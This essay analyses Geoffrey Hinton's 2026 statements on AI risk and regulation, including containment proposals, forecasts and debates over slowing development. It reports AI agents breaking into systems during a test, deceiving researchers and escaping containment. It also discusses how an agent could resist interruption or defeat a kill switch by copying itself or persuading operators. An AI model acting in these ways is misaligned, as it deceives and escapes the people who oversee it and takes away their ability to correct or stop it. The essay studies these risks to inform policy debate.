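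LeCun sees the same incidents mainly as engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). How much the attack should change an extinction-risk estimate depends on this disagreement. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If they think the attack was twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one, their odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If they think careless engineering would have produced it just as often in a safe world, their estimate stays at 10%.

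Hinton gave 10% to 20% both before and after the attack. He may already have expected something like it, or his range may be too rough to reflect new evidence.

The attack provides little evidence about the later steps to extinction. These agents broke into computer systems during a test. To wipe out humanity, their successors would need to avoid being switched off, acquire the means to kill billions of people, and have a goal that killing people would serve. People can reasonably worry that more capable agents could get that far, but nothing that happened at Hugging Face shows how likely that is.

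### Trump and "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). CFi reports that on 8 October Trump posted that the White House would regard anyone who kept using the old name as an enemy. Within hours Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, had renamed one of its products from AIForce to SIForce.

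Hinton told the Guardian that Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" showed he understood "almost nothing" about AI, and called him "a corrupt, senile felon". The insult adds nothing to the argument, but Hinton has a good point about the word. He said it had been a technical term for at least 20 years for something that surpasses human intelligence in every respect. If anything, the term is older than he suggested, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in the title of a 1998 paper. Calling every chatbot a superintelligence leaves officials without a name for the systems that Hinton thinks could take over. Still, politicians rename things for many reasons, so Trump's misuse of the word is weak evidence about how much he understands.

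His administration's policy matters more. Scribner reports that Trump wants faster AI development to compete with China and help the economy grow. When Trump telephoned Huang during the All-In Summit, he told the audience that AI would not take over the world and called the idea a hoax. That claim is at odds with the new name, because the possibility of a takeover would be much harder to dismiss if the systems were superintelligent in Hinton's sense.

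The Trump administration has taken some steps on safety. In September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. Two days before the interview appeared, the administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for testing, Reuters reports. Hinton says companies should not be left to regulate themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026), but the accord leaves them to do so.

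### The scientists' letter

On the day the interview appeared, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about AI models capable of cyberattacks. They wrote that unless developers change their methods, future incidents will be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure".

The signatories asked organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict containment at once. In the short term this includes airgapping, or physically disconnecting the computers from the internet. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that they wanted this to be the default for models that can hack. They also called for independent oversight, more safety research and an international body to set containment standards. Companies would report every containment failure to this body, which would keep a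 register and eventually make it public.

Nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian. They included Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto. Lie told Riehl (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026) that the authors had drafted the document after talking to people in both AI and computer security.

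These requests are based on break-ins that companies have admitted, so a reader can support them without accepting Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate. LeCun did not sign, but his view that the incidents were engineering failures is also a reason to want better containment. Airgapping can protect the outside world while a company tests a model, but customers want agents that can use the internet, and the protection ends when the company connects them.

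The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was closer to the signatories' view. In September he had suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and include a system for reporting incidents.

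## The November 2026 interview and the case for regulation

Hinton doubts that open letters will be enough to make governments act. He told Robert Booth, in an interview the Guardian published on 3 November 2026, that it might take a serious incident to bring proper regulation of AI. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’* takes its title from his gloomiest remark. He said only that this might be so, and he also denied being a "doomer" and thought there was still time. He had expressed a similar regret on the day of his Nobel Prize.

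He also warned of "a huge gap between rich and poor" and of "society being torn apart". This could happen even if people keep control of AI. If a company replaces its staff with software, the money it used to pay in wages goes to its owners and to whoever sells the software. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported Hinton's view that rich people will use AI to replace workers, and quoted him as saying, "That is the capitalist system." Governments could tax the gains and share them out, but the safety rules he proposes would not do this.

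### The "Chernobyl" forecast

"Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," Hinton told Booth. He imagined an AI-powered attack on energy systems causing a "massive brownout" that takes down power grids or the world financial system for a long time. The attackers could be AI agents acting on their own or people using AI. Hinton did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident, as Landymore (2026) explains in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He said the world could recover, but its leaders, "other than Trump", would take notice.

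Unlike his extinction-risk estimate, this forecast has a deadline close enough to check. It fails if no such incident happens by 31 December 2027. But Hinton set no minimum size, so people could argue afterwards about whether almost any outage counts. A reasonable test might require that either a million people lose electricity for a day or a major payment system stops for a day, and that an official investigation finds AI carried out a substantial part of an attack. The investigation is needed because large outages can have other causes. In April 2025 a blackout hit nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and investigators blamed a surge in voltage. Hinton also gave no probability. "We'll see" sounds almost certain, but if he privately thought the chance was 60%, a miss would count much less against him than if he was nearly sure.

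Eight days after the interview appeared, a week of failures began that could easily have been mistaken for the start of the Chernobyl he had spoken of. Microsoft's email and office software went down worldwide on 11 November. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded aircraft across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the next day.

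The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, according to an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. AI did play an indirect part in the NSA's outage. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had failed to restart after engineers patched flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Hackers did breach one unclassified CIA system that month, but it was not clear who they were.

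None of these events fits Hinton's description, which requires an attack. Goldstein (2026) writes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the lack of an attacker was the frightening part. That worry is reasonable, but it differs from Hinton's.

He also predicts that a disaster would bring regulation. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster gives this mixed support, because the fear it caused led to drastic policies as well as careful ones. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents only five months after the explosion in April 1986. The following year, Italians voted against nuclear power, and their country closed its reactors.

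### The profit motive

Hinton's case for regulation has changed little since his Today interview in December 2024. He said then that the profit motive would not be enough to make large companies develop AI safely, and that only government regulation could force them to do more safety research.

The argument starts with costs. Safety research takes staff and computing power that a company could use to improve its products. The company pays the whole bill but gets only a small part of the benefit, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. Suppose a $1 billion research programme reduced the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. The expected benefit to the world would be

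0.0001 × $100 trillion = $10 billion

which is ten times the cost. A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected benefit is at most $100 million, a tenth of the cost. If it cares only about profit, it will not pay for the programme. The figures are invented, but the same gap appears whenever the possible harm is far larger than the company.

Competition makes this worse, since a company that pays for safety anyway may fall behind rivals that don't. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Fortune reported that Hinton made a similar point to CBS in April 2025, warning that a profit-driven race might be increasing the danger. He suggested that companies spend about a third of their computing power on safety. A legal requirement would remove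 the disadvantage of being careful, because every competitor would have to pay too.

The argument is strongest for rare, enormous harms. Companies already have good commercial reasons to prevent everyday failures, because few customers will keep paying for an agent that deletes their files. A national law also cannot remove the pressure from foreign rivals it doesn't cover.

Hinton had just joined calls to slow AI development (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*) when he addressed a private briefing in Washington for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders convened the briefing, and the other speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Afterwards Hinton told reporters how long Congress had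 left to regulate AI: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (International Business Times, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Warns Time Is Running Out For Congress*).

Hinton was slightly more hopeful after the briefing, but pointed out that the senators who came were the ones already worried, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview he gave on 6 October. His deadline for Congress conflicts with his forecast of an incident, because if the incident comes in late 2027 and politicians start writing a law only then, they will miss the deadline.

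### The carbon-dioxide example

Ma reported an example Hinton gave the Atlantic on 24 September of how an AI agent with a harmless goal could become dangerous. If asked to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people made the request because they wanted a better world to live in, so killing them is probably not what they intended.

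More intelligence corrects the mistake in this example, but it doesn't solve the harder problem Stuart Russell raised with his coffee-fetching robot. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of reaching its carbon target if people can interrupt it and a 95% chance if they can't. If it always picks the plan most likely to succeed, it will stop people from interrupting it, however well it understands what they meant. Hinton said that even a benevolent AI much smarter than people would often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

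Designers can try to make staying under human control part of an agent's goal. They then have to check that the trained agent has this goal, rather than behaving well only when people are watching. Hinton pointed out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had conspired to deceive the researchers about what they were doing.

The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton also told CNN that emergency switches would not hold up in the long run. That week a Republican senator had tried to fast-track a bill giving the government power to shut down dangerous AI systems, but another Republican's objection blocked the attempt. Such a power could still be useful against today's agents, but a system could defeat it by copying itself elsewhere or persuading its operators not to shut it down.

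### Drug approval, a steering wheel and a ban

Hinton would rather have regulators act before AI models are released. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a company to provide evidence that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. He wants AI developers to carry the same burden of proof, with independent evaluators testing their models. He told the Atlantic that the senators had responded well to the comparison.

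The comparison with drugs is more useful for deciding who should prove safety than for deciding what would count as proof. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a fatal reaction, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. This works because future patients resemble those in the trial. An AI agent may behave differently once it has access to real money and computers, or when it can detect that it is being tested. Requiring approval before release would also not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked the company. Regulators would also need authority inside the laboratories, for example to enforce the containment that Hinton and other scientists requested in October.

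Hinton told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Its purpose, he said, is not to stop people developing things or getting rich from them. Yet in October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

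These proposals are more compatible than his steering-wheel metaphor suggests. The ban is conditional, so it resembles drug approval for one exceptionally dangerous product, while developers of other AI could continue subject to testing. The metaphor doesn't fit because a regulator must be able to refuse approval, which is a form of braking. A week after the briefing, Sanders went further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

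A ban would also have to specify at what point a developer must stop, and the statement does not. This matters because companies develop medical AI and pursue superintelligence with the same general models, which are getting better at biology, programming and hacking.

### Objections to regulation

In September, President Trump rejected calls for greater oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). His concern about competition with China is a serious objection to a long halt in the United States alone, but a weaker objection to a few weeks of independent testing.

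Yann LeCun raised a different objection in October 2023. He told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive, and accused companies of using safety as a pretext for rules that would protect them from competition. He is right that a large company can afford an expensive approval process more easily than a start-up can, but a law could exempt less capable models. He also called the debate about existential risk premature because no AI could yet learn as well as a cat. That argument for waiting is harder to accept after a summer in which AI agents escaped from several companies' tests.

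When Channel 4 News interviewed Hinton in November 2026, he was unconvinced by Anthropic's argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first. He asked whether it might be better to "just try and slow everything down anyway", according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), published on 20 November. Hinton had used the China argument himself in May 2023, when he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't" (Fortune, 2023). He could say that he was predicting China's behaviour then, not recommending a race. But anyone proposing a slowdown still has to explain why China would join it, and Hinton's best answer is that no government wants to lose control to AI.

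### Voluntary slowing

Some companies say they want to slow down too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and admitted that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". OpenAI and SpaceX backed him. Hinton told the Atlantic that voluntary slowing was better than nothing but not good enough. He told Channel 4 News it was good that Anthropic at least warned of the dangers, but he also saw a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity and far too little effort to prevent it.

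On 30 November, Anthropic announced in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. Amodei wants a law that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace.

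Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the risk. Hinton would agree that those choices matter, but would not expect companies to make the right ones unless governments require them to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

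Forecasters have estimated how long a delay such measures would cause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its figure for the training delay in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect of the waiting periods.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
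|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (median) |
| 14-day wait after training each model | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after training each model | superintelligence | 126 days |

The waiting periods gain more time because they apply to every new model, but their effect is still limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. The exact numbers depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development. But even 126 days is only about a third of a year, while Amodei wrote in his September essay of gaining "an extra year or two".

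Lifland welcomes Amodei's proposals but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development immediately and then negotiate an international deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

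In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all when Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days but has committed Anthropic to only 14. Given Hinton's account of the profit motive, this is roughly what we should expect from a company that worries about safety but whose competitors have not agreed to wait.
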